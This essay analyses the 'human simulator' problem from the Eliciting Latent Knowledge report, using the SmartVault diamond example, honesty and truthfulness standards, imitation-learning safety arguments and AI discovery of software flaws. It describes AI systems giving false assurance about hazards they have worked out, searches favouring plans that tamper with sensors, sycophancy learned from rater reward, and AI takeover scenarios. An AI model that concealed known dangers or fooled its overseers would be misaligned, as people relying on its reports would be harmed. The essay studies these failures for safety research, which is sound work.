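# When a superhuman AI reports what people would believe: lost knowledge or added danger?

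## What a human simulator is

A human simulator is an AI model that answers questions with what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. Nobody would notice or mind this while the model and the person understand a situation equally well. It becomes a problem when the model has worked out more than the person could but still tells people only what they would have believed anyway. Do they then merely gain nothing, or are they worse off than if they had asked a competent human adviser?

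Some people think the model's extra knowledge is only wasted, so the outcome is the same one human advisers would have produced. Others expect something worse, because the model will give reassurance about dangers people cannot see and endorse conclusions about which people are confidently wrong. The standard description of the model both sides are arguing about comes from a thought experiment about a diamond.

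### The diamond in the vault

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and moving parts that can combine in complicated ways to stop a robber. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to run the machinery, and so builds an AI to do it.

The core of this AI is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether examples of this predicted footage look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences, and the vault carries out one whose predicted footage scores well.

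Some of these plans are simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish, but many are not. The design is attractive because people can judge a plan by how it turns out on screen, without understanding the plan itself. This is also its weakness, because some of the incomprehensible plans swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling on a blog, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The footage looks perfect, so a search for good-looking footage favors plans like that.

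The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but not satisfactory, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around any number of sensors, and partly because an owner who must keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the security system is already in trouble.

They look instead to the predictor. Once the photograph covers the lens, the camera no longer shows the room. A predictor that ignored the photograph would wrongly forecast footage of an empty pedestal. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must account for the photograph somewhere in its computation. In that sense, it "knows" the diamond is gone.

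"Knows" is hard to define precisely, and the document gives only informal signs that a model knows something. The question is about a straightforward fact in the world, and the right and wrong answers are very different. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that feature improves the model's predictions. Some cases will be borderline, but a stolen diamond replaced with a fake is a clear case.

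So the owner would like to ask questions, and the proposal is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Training it on hard cases wouldn't work, because the people supplying the answers would often get them wrong, but the owner can train it on easy ones. In these, a weak AI operates the vault, its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and its attempts at tampering are obvious. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter is trained on their answers. The owner hopes that a reporter that answers the easy questions properly will also answer the hard ones properly.

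This hope is somewhat plausible, because the predictor has already done the difficult part, and putting its results into words might well be the most natural thing for a reporter to learn.

### Two reporters with the same marks

To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues model both the predictor's thinking and the person's as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Its probabilities let you fix the values of some variables and calculate how likely different values are for the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's net is much coarser and might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

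One reporter that training could produce is the direct translator, which puts the predictor's understanding into human terms. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and gives the human description that matches its location. Its answer does not depend on what the footage looks like.

The other is the human simulator. It simulates how the person would reason from the footage and the action sequence, and reports what the person would conclude.

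The document includes a worked example with code, set in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules), and the code boils down to two short formulas. Let *w* stand for a way the world might be, and let *P*(*w*) be the probability the predictor gives it. For a yes-or-no question *q*:

Direct translator's probability of "yes" = Σ *P*(*w*) × (1 if *q* is true in *w*, otherwise 0)

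Human simulator's probability of "yes" = Σ *P*(*w*) × (the probability a person would give *q* after seeing how *w* looks on camera)

The formulas sum over all possible worlds and differ in a single factor. The human simulator uses everything the predictor has worked out to calculate how things will look to a human.

In all three vault cases, a robber has taken the diamond and the predictor gets this right. The question each time is "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

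| Case | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see the truth | A robber walks out carrying the diamond | No | No |
| People are unsure | The picture cuts out and does not come back | No | Hard to say |
| People are confidently wrong | A convincing fake sits on the pedestal | No | Yes |

The bottom row contains most of what is alarming about the human simulator. The middle row is also a problem, because the owner gets an uncertain answer even though the predictor has the right one. But the owner at least knows to investigate.

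By design, the training set contains only cases from the top row, with answers supplied by people who watched the footage. Suppose a reporter is scored by how many of its answers differ from theirs. The human simulator always scores zero, because it gives the answers those people would give. Again assuming the predictor is right, the direct translator's score is the number of cases the people got wrong. If they got none wrong, it also scores zero, and the scores cannot distinguish the two reporters. Collecting more of the same data does not help. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a million examples in which the diamond is safe and people say so fit "the diamond is safe" and "people think the diamond is safe" equally well.

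Now suppose that one of ten thousand clips contains a fake good enough to fool the person labelling it, so the label is "yes". The direct translator correctly answers "no", but this counts as an error because it doesn't match the label. The human simulator answers "yes" and still has no errors. This difference pushes training that minimises errors towards the human simulator.

The human simulator gains only from systematic errors, which a person would make again on seeing the same footage. If a tired labeller hits the wrong key, no reporter could predict the slip from the footage, so both reporters are marked wrong.

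How well a rule fits the training labels doesn't fully determine whether a model learns it, because learning methods favour some kinds of solution before they have seen any data. In an appendix on labelling errors, Christiano and colleagues argue that if a method favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still find the direct translator when there were a few mistakes. They call this a margin of error. A method that could learn the direct translator from 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They also suggest a more forgiving score, which would penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some other answer is better. So although one bad label leaves "say what the questioner thinks is true" as the only rule that fits perfectly, as the popular version of the argument says, training won't necessarily find that rule.

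A learning method that prefers simplicity can favor either the direct translator or the human simulator, depending on how complex the predictor is. The human simulator has to contain a working model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But that dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more complex. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the entry for "diamond" is long and the entry for "how many people are in the room" is longer, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. At some point, simulating a person becomes the simpler option. The document doesn't estimate where that point lies, and it rejects a training strategy as soon as anyone can describe a plausible case that defeats it. Its argument therefore shows only that training could produce a human simulator.

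Collecting harder training data rules out some human simulators but not all of them. Suppose a person operates the vault and tries to fool the onlookers, and the labels come from the operator, who knows what she did. A reporter that simulates an onlooker will now get some training answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates a person who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of will get them all right. It fails only when the vault's AI finds a trick that depends on something no human understands, such as an obscure physical fact about transistors, and no operator could have put that trick in the training set on purpose.

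The simulated person may be a bored labeller with ten seconds to spare, or the best-informed human imaginable with excellent tools and plenty of time. Christiano and colleagues use the name "human simulator" in every case. The choice of person makes a large practical difference, because a better one leaves fewer situations in the bottom row of the table.

### Honest or truthful

It is not quite right to call the direct translator truthful or the human simulator a liar. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a paper on standards for AI speech, distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, which people confuse in everyday talk. An honest system states only what it believes, while a truthful system states only, or almost only, what is true. The paper calls a system "undeluded" if its beliefs are true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful.

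The direct translator is honest, but whether its answers are true depends on the predictor. If a robber fools the predictor as well as the owner, the direct translator will honestly but wrongly report that the diamond is safe.

The human simulator is not honest, because its answers follow from someone else's beliefs. But it may often be truthful, because people are often right. It will get full marks on any test whose answers the examiners know, and the vault's training set was such a test.

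It is awkward to talk about the beliefs of a system with two parts. Evans and colleagues have a good analogy, though they were not writing about the vault. A company's spokesperson says something that she believes but others at the company know is false. One might say that the company has lied although the spokesperson has not. In the vault example, the predictor is like the other staff and the reporter is like the spokesperson.

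Partly because of difficulties like this, they would rather hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which does not require anyone to decide what a machine believes. A system would violate this standard by making a negligent falsehood, which is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. Telling the owner that the diamond is safe, when the predictor has already accounted for the fake, fits that description well. The standard is difficult to enforce because somebody has to judge whether the statement is likely to be false, and in the bottom row of the table a human judge working from the footage would accept it.

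A human simulator can do all this without intending anything, including to mislead its owner. It applies the same procedure in all three rows, and its answer is true in the top row and false in the bottom row only because of how well people can read each scene. Evans and colleagues also leave intention out of their definition of an AI "lie", which is a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. They argue that the harm does not depend on whether the system believes what it says. An AI that schemes against its owner is a separate worry. A human simulator could report that a fake diamond is real even if an investigator found no motive in it.

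### Where such a model could come from

The vault is imaginary, but developers train real language models on similar signals, largely text that people wrote and people's ratings of the models' answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describe how each can go wrong. A model that learns to imitate human writing may reproduce human errors. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model that learns to produce answers people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect, since those errors don't lower its ratings. Burns and his colleagues attribute these problems to what the training rewards rather than to what the model can work out, so they doubt that larger models will fix them.

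Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, are a little more hopeful about some of these errors. If a model already understands the right concept well, that concept alone may be a simpler fit to its feedback than the concept plus scattered human mistakes. Experiments in which strong models learn from weaker ones give this some support. Systematic mistakes are easier to learn because a simple rule can capture them. If raters tend to reward agreement, for example, a model can earn a lot of reward by learning to agree with the user.

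## The claim that it is no worse than a human adviser

Engineers who approve bridges and doctors who approve treatments are sometimes wrong. If an AI model told people exactly what a competent engineer or doctor would have told them, they should end up no better or worse off than if they had asked that person. The model may know much more, and it is unfortunate if people don't hear it, but they don't normally say that an adviser harmed them by failing to be superhuman.

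This mild view has much in its favor. If the simulated person is a well-informed expert with plenty of time, many people would get better advice than they get now, at any hour and for very little money. Human mistakes are also familiar. Second opinions, inspections and insurance exist because advisers make them, and these safeguards would presumably still help if a machine made the same mistakes.

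A well-known description of the worry about human simulators fits the mild view. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a strong model, the student, learns from labels produced by a weaker model, the supervisor. The supervisor stands in for people and the student for a superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues warn that a superhuman model might simply imitate its human supervisor, "outputting human-level capabilities rather than its latent superhuman capabilities". This sounds as if it would waste the model's abilities but do no further harm.

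They also have a measure of how much is wasted, which they call the performance gap recovered:

Performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that agrees with its supervisor on every question gets the supervisor's score and recovers none of the gap, which the mild view in effect treats as the worst possible outcome.

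But the student and the supervisor take the same test. In the example near the start of the paper, by contrast, a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and people have to judge whether it is safe to run. A human simulator would give a human-level answer about superhuman code. A human adviser would not ordinarily have had to approve such code, because no human would have written it. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a plain-language account of the same work, also describes the problem in harsher terms, as a strong model that learns to imitate all its supervisor's errors.

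Training a model to say what human evaluators believe can go wrong in two ways. The model might make only claims that the evaluators can check. This is a competitiveness problem, because its answers are sound but unremarkable and a rival model that says more will be more useful. Or the model might make false claims that the evaluators can't tell are false, which is a misalignment problem.

The mild view assumes the human simulator has only the competitiveness problem. But it also answers questions people can't check. When asked about a fake diamond that would fool anyone, it reports that the diamond is safe.

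### Forgone knowledge and added harm

Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions in a year, 50 of which involve a serious hazard. It could get advice from competent people, a human simulator or a direct translator.

| Adviser | Hazards caught | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people | 30 | 20 |
| Human simulator | 30 | 20 |
| Direct translator | 48 | 2 |

The direct translator misses two hazards because the predictor behind it got those cases wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every hazard is equally bad, nobody raises a false alarm, and the company acts on every warning.

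Forgone knowledge is the benefit the company loses because the model doesn't report what it knows. Added harm is the amount by which the company ends up below the human adviser baseline, the outcome it would have got by asking competent people. Counted in hazards caught:

Forgone knowledge = direct translator − competent people = 48 − 30 = 18

Added harm = competent people − human simulator = 30 − 30 = 0

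The two figures add up to the gap between the direct translator and the human simulator. If the human simulator had caught only 25 hazards, the company would still have forgone 18 warnings and would also have suffered added harm from 5 hazards.

Forgone knowledge can be a large loss. If the hazards are explosions at chemical plants, 18 missing warnings are a disaster, and an investigator who later found all 18 represented inside the model would be understandably angry. This is consistent with the mild view, which is only that the company would have had the same explosions if it had asked people, so the company has no grounds to regret asking the model instead.

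### What the zero depends on

The zero came from the way the example was set up. It depends on four conditions:

1. The simulator faces the same cases as human advisers would.
2. Those cases were not selected for looking good to people.
3. The simulator's answers carry the doubt a person would have, and that doubt tracks error, so that people are less sure where they are more often wrong.
4. People give its answers no more weight than a person's, and the answers replace no other check.

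A company with a very capable AI would probably face different decisions from the original 1,000, because it would consider factory designs and software that none of its staff could have produced. Suppose the new decisions contain 100 hazards, of which people can recognise 40. The human simulator now gives 40 good warnings, ten more than before, but it misses 60 hazards, up from 20. Although it is exactly as good as a person on each decision, the company is exposed to 40 more unrecognised hazards than if it had kept to human advisers and plans they could follow. The new plans may be valuable enough to justify the added risk, which is a reason to count the benefits as well.

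Selection is a little more subtle, because rejecting plans that look bad is harmless in itself. Suppose the company throws out the 30 decisions its advisers flagged and draws replacements from the same pool until it has 1,000 that pass. Of the 970 that passed the first time, 20 were hazardous, so the final 1,000 should contain about 21 hazards, which is hardly any change. Human advisers would have rejected the same plans.

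The problem arises when a search ranks plans by how good they will look, because a plan that fakes its result can look better than one that achieves it. Christiano and colleagues point out that if training produced a human simulator, the SmartVault would again have an incentive to tamper with its sensors wherever tampering could fool the human. A search could in principle exploit a panel of real people in the same way, but real people are too slow to score a million plans.

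Suppose that in 10 of the 30 cases people catch, they express doubt without identifying the hazard. They say "I'm not sure about this one", and the company looks more closely and finds it. A simulator that reports only the more likely of "safe" and "unsafe" might label all 10 safe. The company would then catch 20 hazards, and the added harm would be 10.

An AI that copies a person's doubt would mislead the company no more than a human adviser would, even when people are confidently wrong. But this holds only while the cases stay exactly the same. If the AI takes the company even a little further into territory where people make mistakes, the company would need doubt that grows with those mistakes to know when to slow down.

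The last condition can fail even if every answer stays the same. Say the company has always sent an inspector to look at approved projects, and the inspector finds 12 of the 20 hazards that the advisers missed, so eight get through. The company then buys a human simulator, is impressed by it, and cancels the inspections. The simulator still catches 30 hazards, but now all 20 that it misses get through. That is 12 more than before, even though the simulator gives the same answers a person would have given.

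So the mild view could be false even if the model simulated human judgment perfectly. Of the four conditions, only the one about doubt concerns the content of the model's answers. The other three concern which questions the model receives and what people do with its answers.

### Why some researchers trust imitation

Several researchers have defended imitating people as a relatively safe way to build AI. Most of them mean an AI that acts as a person would, which is slightly different from one that answers questions as a person would.

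Michael Cohen, a computer scientist, suggests in *Just Imitate Humans?* that researchers could put a group of willing people in a house with a computer, show them things, and train a model on whatever they type in response. This seems pretty safe to him, and he thinks it might also be powerful, because there could be very many imitations, each running much faster than human thought. If he is right, the competitiveness problem may be smaller than it looks.

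*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the idea a mathematical basis. Its imitator keeps a large set of candidate models of the person it is copying, each weighted by how well it fits what the person has done. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it. If one candidate gives a 70% probability that the person would go left and 30% that they would go right, and another gives 50% for each, the imitator goes left with probability 50% and right with probability 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it hands the decision back to the person. It does this more often when the candidates' predictions differ more.

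They tested this on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three very fussy clients. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator consulted the agent about 487 times on average, or in roughly 4% of the cases where a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

Their main theorem is that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person acting the whole time, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting. Write *p* for the event's probability when the person acts. Leaving out a small correction, the event's probability under the imitator is at most:

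*K* / (ln(*K* / 27*p*))³

*K* grows with the length of time, the number of possible actions and the difficulty of identifying the right model of the person. The theorem also excludes a small chance that the imitator drops the right candidate. The bound falls very slowly as *p* shrinks, because *p* is inside a logarithm. With the settings of the travel example and equal starting weights for all the candidates, *K* is about 10⁵⁹, and the bound drops below 1 only when *p* is smaller than one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹. The theorem therefore shows that very unlikely events stay unlikely in the limit, but it gives no useful guarantee about any risk a real company would recognise. In simulation, the imitator did far better than the formula guarantees.

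The theorem also depends on two assumptions that matter for the mild view. First, one of the candidates must match the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many settings. Second, the setting must be "fair", meaning that an action has the same effect whether the person or the imitator chose it. This is very close to requiring that people give the model's answers no more weight than a person's. If people believe "it's safe" more readily when a machine says it, the setting isn't fair and the theorem doesn't apply.

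A bigger difference between the theorem and the vault is how actions are chosen. Every action in the theorem comes either from the person or from something that tries to act like the person, so the person might have brought about any situation that arises. In the vault, only the reporter imitates a person, while a search picks plans that no person would have thought of.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a less technical argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that took over and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and training strongly favours good imitations. Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking control of its behaviour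 to pursue its own goals.

One of the six comes from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019). A model that imitates people has to learn something about how they plan, and it may get this slightly wrong. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, while the model infers the same kind of planning without the limit, which could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model capable of taking over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. No person has ever planned by first taking over the world as a precaution, so a model that fits its data well has no basis for inferring that people plan like that.

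This is a good reply, but the argument is about extinction and doesn't carry over to bad advice. We can safely rule out extinction because causing it would be so unlike a person. But a person would tell the owner of the vault that a perfect fake is a real diamond, and a better imitation of that person is more certain to make the same mistake.

The argument also does not cover every system that began as an imitator. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible, and they consider long-term planners trained this way a serious danger. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe leading language models as reinforcement learners that developers keep close to a purely predictive model. They argue that this constraint can fail to prevent bad behaviour.

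Robot builders have a more practical reason to favour imitation. A robot that works beside people can't use trial and error to learn not to injure them. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) suggests that some form of imitation may be the only viable approach, partly because human operators show where they think the danger is. For instance, they slow the robot down when someone is nearby, and a learner can learn from this before anything terrible has happened. A human simulator that preserves people's hesitation should also show where they see danger before harm occurs, which is probably the best practical argument for it. This works only for dangers the operator is aware of.

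Paul Christiano, one of the people behind the vault example, has explored a related design that applies the mild view to actions. In *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The hope is that if Arthur turns out to be much cleverer than Hugh expected, the only drawback is that Arthur can't use all of that cleverness to devise excellent plans. People could find and fix such a problem by trial and error.

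But Arthur picks the highest-rated action, which selects for what looks good to Hugh and so breaks one of the conditions that the mild view needs. Replacing ratings with plain imitation is also hard. Christiano notes in *Against mimicry* that a system usually can't copy a person exactly, so the outcome depends on how it approximates that person. He thinks it sensible to fall back on maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well the system reproduced the intended behaviour, although he would like to avoid some of the problems that maximising brings.

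### Compared with what?

The comparison so far has been with competent people, but one could also ask whether the company would have been better off with no AI, or with a model that sometimes declines to answer.

Invented numbers can illustrate these. The original company's human simulator lets 20 hazards through. Suppose that without AI, the company would have made simpler plans containing 10 hazards, and its people would have caught 8 of them. Suppose also that a more cautious model would have declined to advise on 100 of the 1,000 decisions, including 15 of the 20 with an uncaught hazard, and the company would have dropped all 100.

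| Alternative | Hazards that get through | Extra hazards with the human simulator | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the same plans | 20 | 0 | People are slower and cost more |
| No AI; people make simpler plans | 2 | 18 | The company loses whatever the AI's plans were worth |
| A model that declines 100 decisions | 5 | 15 | The company drops 85 decisions that were fine |

The model behaves identically in every row, so whether it did harm depends entirely on what it is compared with. Compared with having no adviser, it helps. A small firm that can't afford one would have let all 50 hazards through, and the human simulator prevents 30 of them.

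A world without such AI may not be possible. Christiano and colleagues consider not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results, but they worry that these systems could work so well that someone would deploy them despite significant risks. A company that refuses to deploy them may then have to compete with companies that do.

Competent people remain the most useful comparison for this dispute, since the mild view is a claim about them. But if they only judge the AI's plans, the comparison leaves out any harm that comes from those plans being stranger or more likely to fool people. The human adviser baseline should therefore include everything that would follow from relying on people, such as their rejecting plans they couldn't understand and keeping inspections in place.

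Unlike a plain human simulator, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator hands a decision back to the person when it is uncertain what she would do. But if a good photograph is taped over the camera lens, every candidate model of the person predicts that she would call the diamond safe, so the imitator doesn't ask her. To decline in that case, a model would have to act on its own knowledge that the footage is misleading. A model that reliably did this would already be telling people part of what it knows.

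## Hazards the model knows of and does not report

The mild view's first condition is that a human simulator faces the same cases human advisers would. Software is a good place to test this. Programmers have reviewed each other's code for decades, so there is a record of which flaws they miss. AI models now find some of those flaws and also write a great deal of new code.

### What counts as a concealed hazard

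A danger is a concealed hazard when the model represents it internally, people cannot see it, and the model's answers leave it out or deny it. All three conditions are necessary. If the model hasn't detected a flaw in a program, its answer is mistaken but conceals nothing. If people can see the flaw, a human simulator will report it. If the model's answer mentions the flaw, the flaw is not concealed, even if the owner ignores the warning.

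It is hard to establish that a model has an internal representation of a danger. Christiano and colleagues have three tests for whether a model gave a wrong answer "despite knowing better". The model must understand the question, which it probably does if it can predict how people would explain the words in it. The answer must be unambiguously wrong, which rules out strange cases such as a thief replacing a diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years. The model must also know that its answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

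For software, a clear case of an unreported hazard would be a model that can predict which input will crash a program but tells the owner that nothing can crash it. General knowledge of security is weaker evidence that a model knows of a particular flaw, since a programmer can pass an exam on a type of flaw and still write one into a program without noticing.

### Silence, false assurance, lying and deception

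Suppose a company asks a model to review the code for a login page, and the model has worked out that a certain series of requests lets anyone in without a password. The model could stay silent about the flaw and discuss only the page's speed and layout, or it could give false assurance by saying that the page is secure. If the company asked about security, silence can mislead it just as badly, because people expect a security review to mention such a flaw.

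In ordinary use, a liar says something she believes is false, and a deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief. A deceiver can do this with true statements. For example, a contractor who had found the flaw could say "I ran all the standard checks and they passed" so that nobody would look further. A human simulator doesn't need intentions, so it can give false assurance without lying or deceiving in this ordinary sense.

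Evans and colleagues define an AI lie without reference to intention. Under their definition, whether a human simulator lies depends on what its training selected for. If the people who labelled its training examples were nearly always right, training pushed it towards the truth, and a false answer on a harder case is more like a mistake in applying what it learned. If they often missed flaws and the model earned reward by agreeing with them, its false assurances are much closer to lies.

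An intruder can get through the login page whichever word we use. The difference between silence and false assurance probably matters most in practice, because an owner who has been told nothing about security may still send the code to a specialist.

### A hundred possible flaws and an unknown fact about transistors

"People cannot see it" could mean that nobody has thought to look, or that looking wouldn't help. Christiano and colleagues give an example of each.

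In one example, the software in the vault's camera has a hundred flaws that a person could think of if they looked. An operator who wants to fool the onlookers thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan around flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The observer would have understood flaw 9 if she had thought of it.

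If the observer drew her three ideas at random from the hundred, she would have a 3% chance of including flaw 9. It would take 23 such observers, working independently, to have a better than even chance that at least one thought of it, and 99 to have a 95% chance. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because people with similar training tend to think of the same flaws first.

A model that simulates this observer will report no sign of tampering, while one that simulates a reviewer who checks all hundred flaws will report that someone has exploited flaw 9.

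Even a simulation of the hurried observer needn't mislead the owner if it copies the doubt she ought to have. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that someone tampered with the camera, with each of the hundred flaws equally likely to have been used. After ruling out three, she should still put the chance at about 9.7%. Reporting this figure gives the owner a good reason to keep looking, while reporting "no sign of tampering" after the same inspection sounds much more reassuring.

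In the other example, the vault's AI uses the obscure fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. Checking all hundred flaws doesn't help here. The hurried observer, the patient reviewer and a panel of the world's best engineers would all call the footage genuine, and so would a model that simulated any of them. Careful doubt is also less useful, because people would have no reason to doubt this footage more than any other.

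Some cases fall between these examples. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person who encrypts a message knows what it says, while an equally clever observer would need an impractically long time to work it out. Similarly, a reviewer might understand a flaw in a minute once somebody explained it, yet have almost no chance of finding it alone.

### Flaws that people had missed for years

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested it on widely used software, as they describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They essentially asked it to find a security flaw in a program, and let it read the code, run the program and check its guesses. Anthropic says that the model worked without any human steering for nearly all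 of the flaws it found.

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine that answered ordinary internet connections. They ran the search a thousand times at a total cost of less than $20,000, and those runs also produced several dozen other findings. A 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, let an attacker anywhere on the internet take complete control of machines running a common file-sharing service.

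They also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on. This flaw was less dangerous, but it had gone unnoticed despite much more scrutiny. Security researchers test FFmpeg by feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes, a technique called fuzzing, and have written papers on how to do this well. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code.

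The OpenBSD flaw is weaker evidence that people couldn't see the danger, because they may not have looked. In Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty code, wonders when a human last read it. He thinks most hackers would have left it alone because they assumed others had already searched it. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that a model can search even the files people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before."

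According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Human experts, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

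The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) is suspicious of these figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he finds it weird that developers have patched so few of the flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic replies that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, and that overworked maintainers have sometimes asked it to slow down. Carlini and colleagues did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed findings, so they can later prove they had them in April, but outsiders still can't check the totals.

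Schneier also denies that Mythos is better at this than other models. If he is right, the ability is more widespread than Anthropic suggests, and other AI tools have indeed made similar finds:

- TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem* describes twelve flaws that the security company AISLE's tools identified in OpenSSL, the library behind most encrypted web traffic. Some dated from 1998, despite decades of review.
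- Microsoft researchers used an AI tool to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 38 fixes that Linux developers have already accepted. The 59 flaws were on average more than eight years old, and three were over 20, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*, which also describes a ten-year-old flaw in the web server software NGINX.

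For comparison, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) analysed 125,000 Linux kernel bugs and found that they stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average. AI tools are probably finding flaws that ordinary review misses, but the averages exaggerate the contrast, because Qu could only count bugs that somebody had already found.

Many of the new finds are also unimportant. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes a large volume of AI-generated reports about obscure parts of the kernel, some of them about flaws that don't exist. One maintainer estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 networking patches he handled in one development cycle were low-priority changes driven by AI.

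The models also miss some things that people know. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports on a system that researchers at the security company Forescout built around Claude models. The system found 66 previously unknown flaws in ten pieces of networking software, but it rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws. A direct translator built on such a model would give valuable warnings but would also miss things that a competent person had found.

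These systems reported the flaws, so they weren't behaving as human simulators. Their findings show that a model can represent dangers that people missed despite many years of review. A human simulator with the same abilities, asked about FFmpeg before anyone knew of the flaw, would have given the reviewers' opinion that nothing was wrong.

The flaws the companies have described are also much more like the hundred flaws in the camera than the fact about transistors, because experts could confirm them once a model pointed them out. A model that simulated a patient enough expert might therefore have reported them too.

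### The flaw was already there

A defender of the mild view can accept all of this. The OpenBSD flaw had existed since 1998. A company that asked a human simulator whether OpenBSD was secure would have got much the same answer as from any expert, bought the same servers and run the same risk. It would have missed a very valuable warning, but the model didn't create the flaw.

This seems right. The number of old flaws that AI systems find indicates how much knowledge is forgone. One reply is that the model also does harm, because its own work creates hazards human advisers would never have faced. Another is that attackers with better-informed tools can find the flaws that defenders were told didn't exist.

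### Hazards in the code the model writes

AI models often write insecure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) on 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether it was secure. The agents produced working code on between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. But the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of the tasks, and the others did so on between 16.4% and 24.7%.

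Other studies also found that models often write insecure code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), seven mostly older models wrote vulnerable code in response to 55.8% of prompts on average, and even the best did so for 48.4%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the agent-written code that otherwise worked correctly.

Many serious flaws never make a program crash, so an owner who tries it out will usually see it working. For instance, a program may check who a user is but not what that user is allowed to do. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) covers an automated system from the security company Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 flaws in open-source projects, 92% of them outside the categories that crash-based testing handles well. The company has not named the affected projects, so nobody else can check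 the count.

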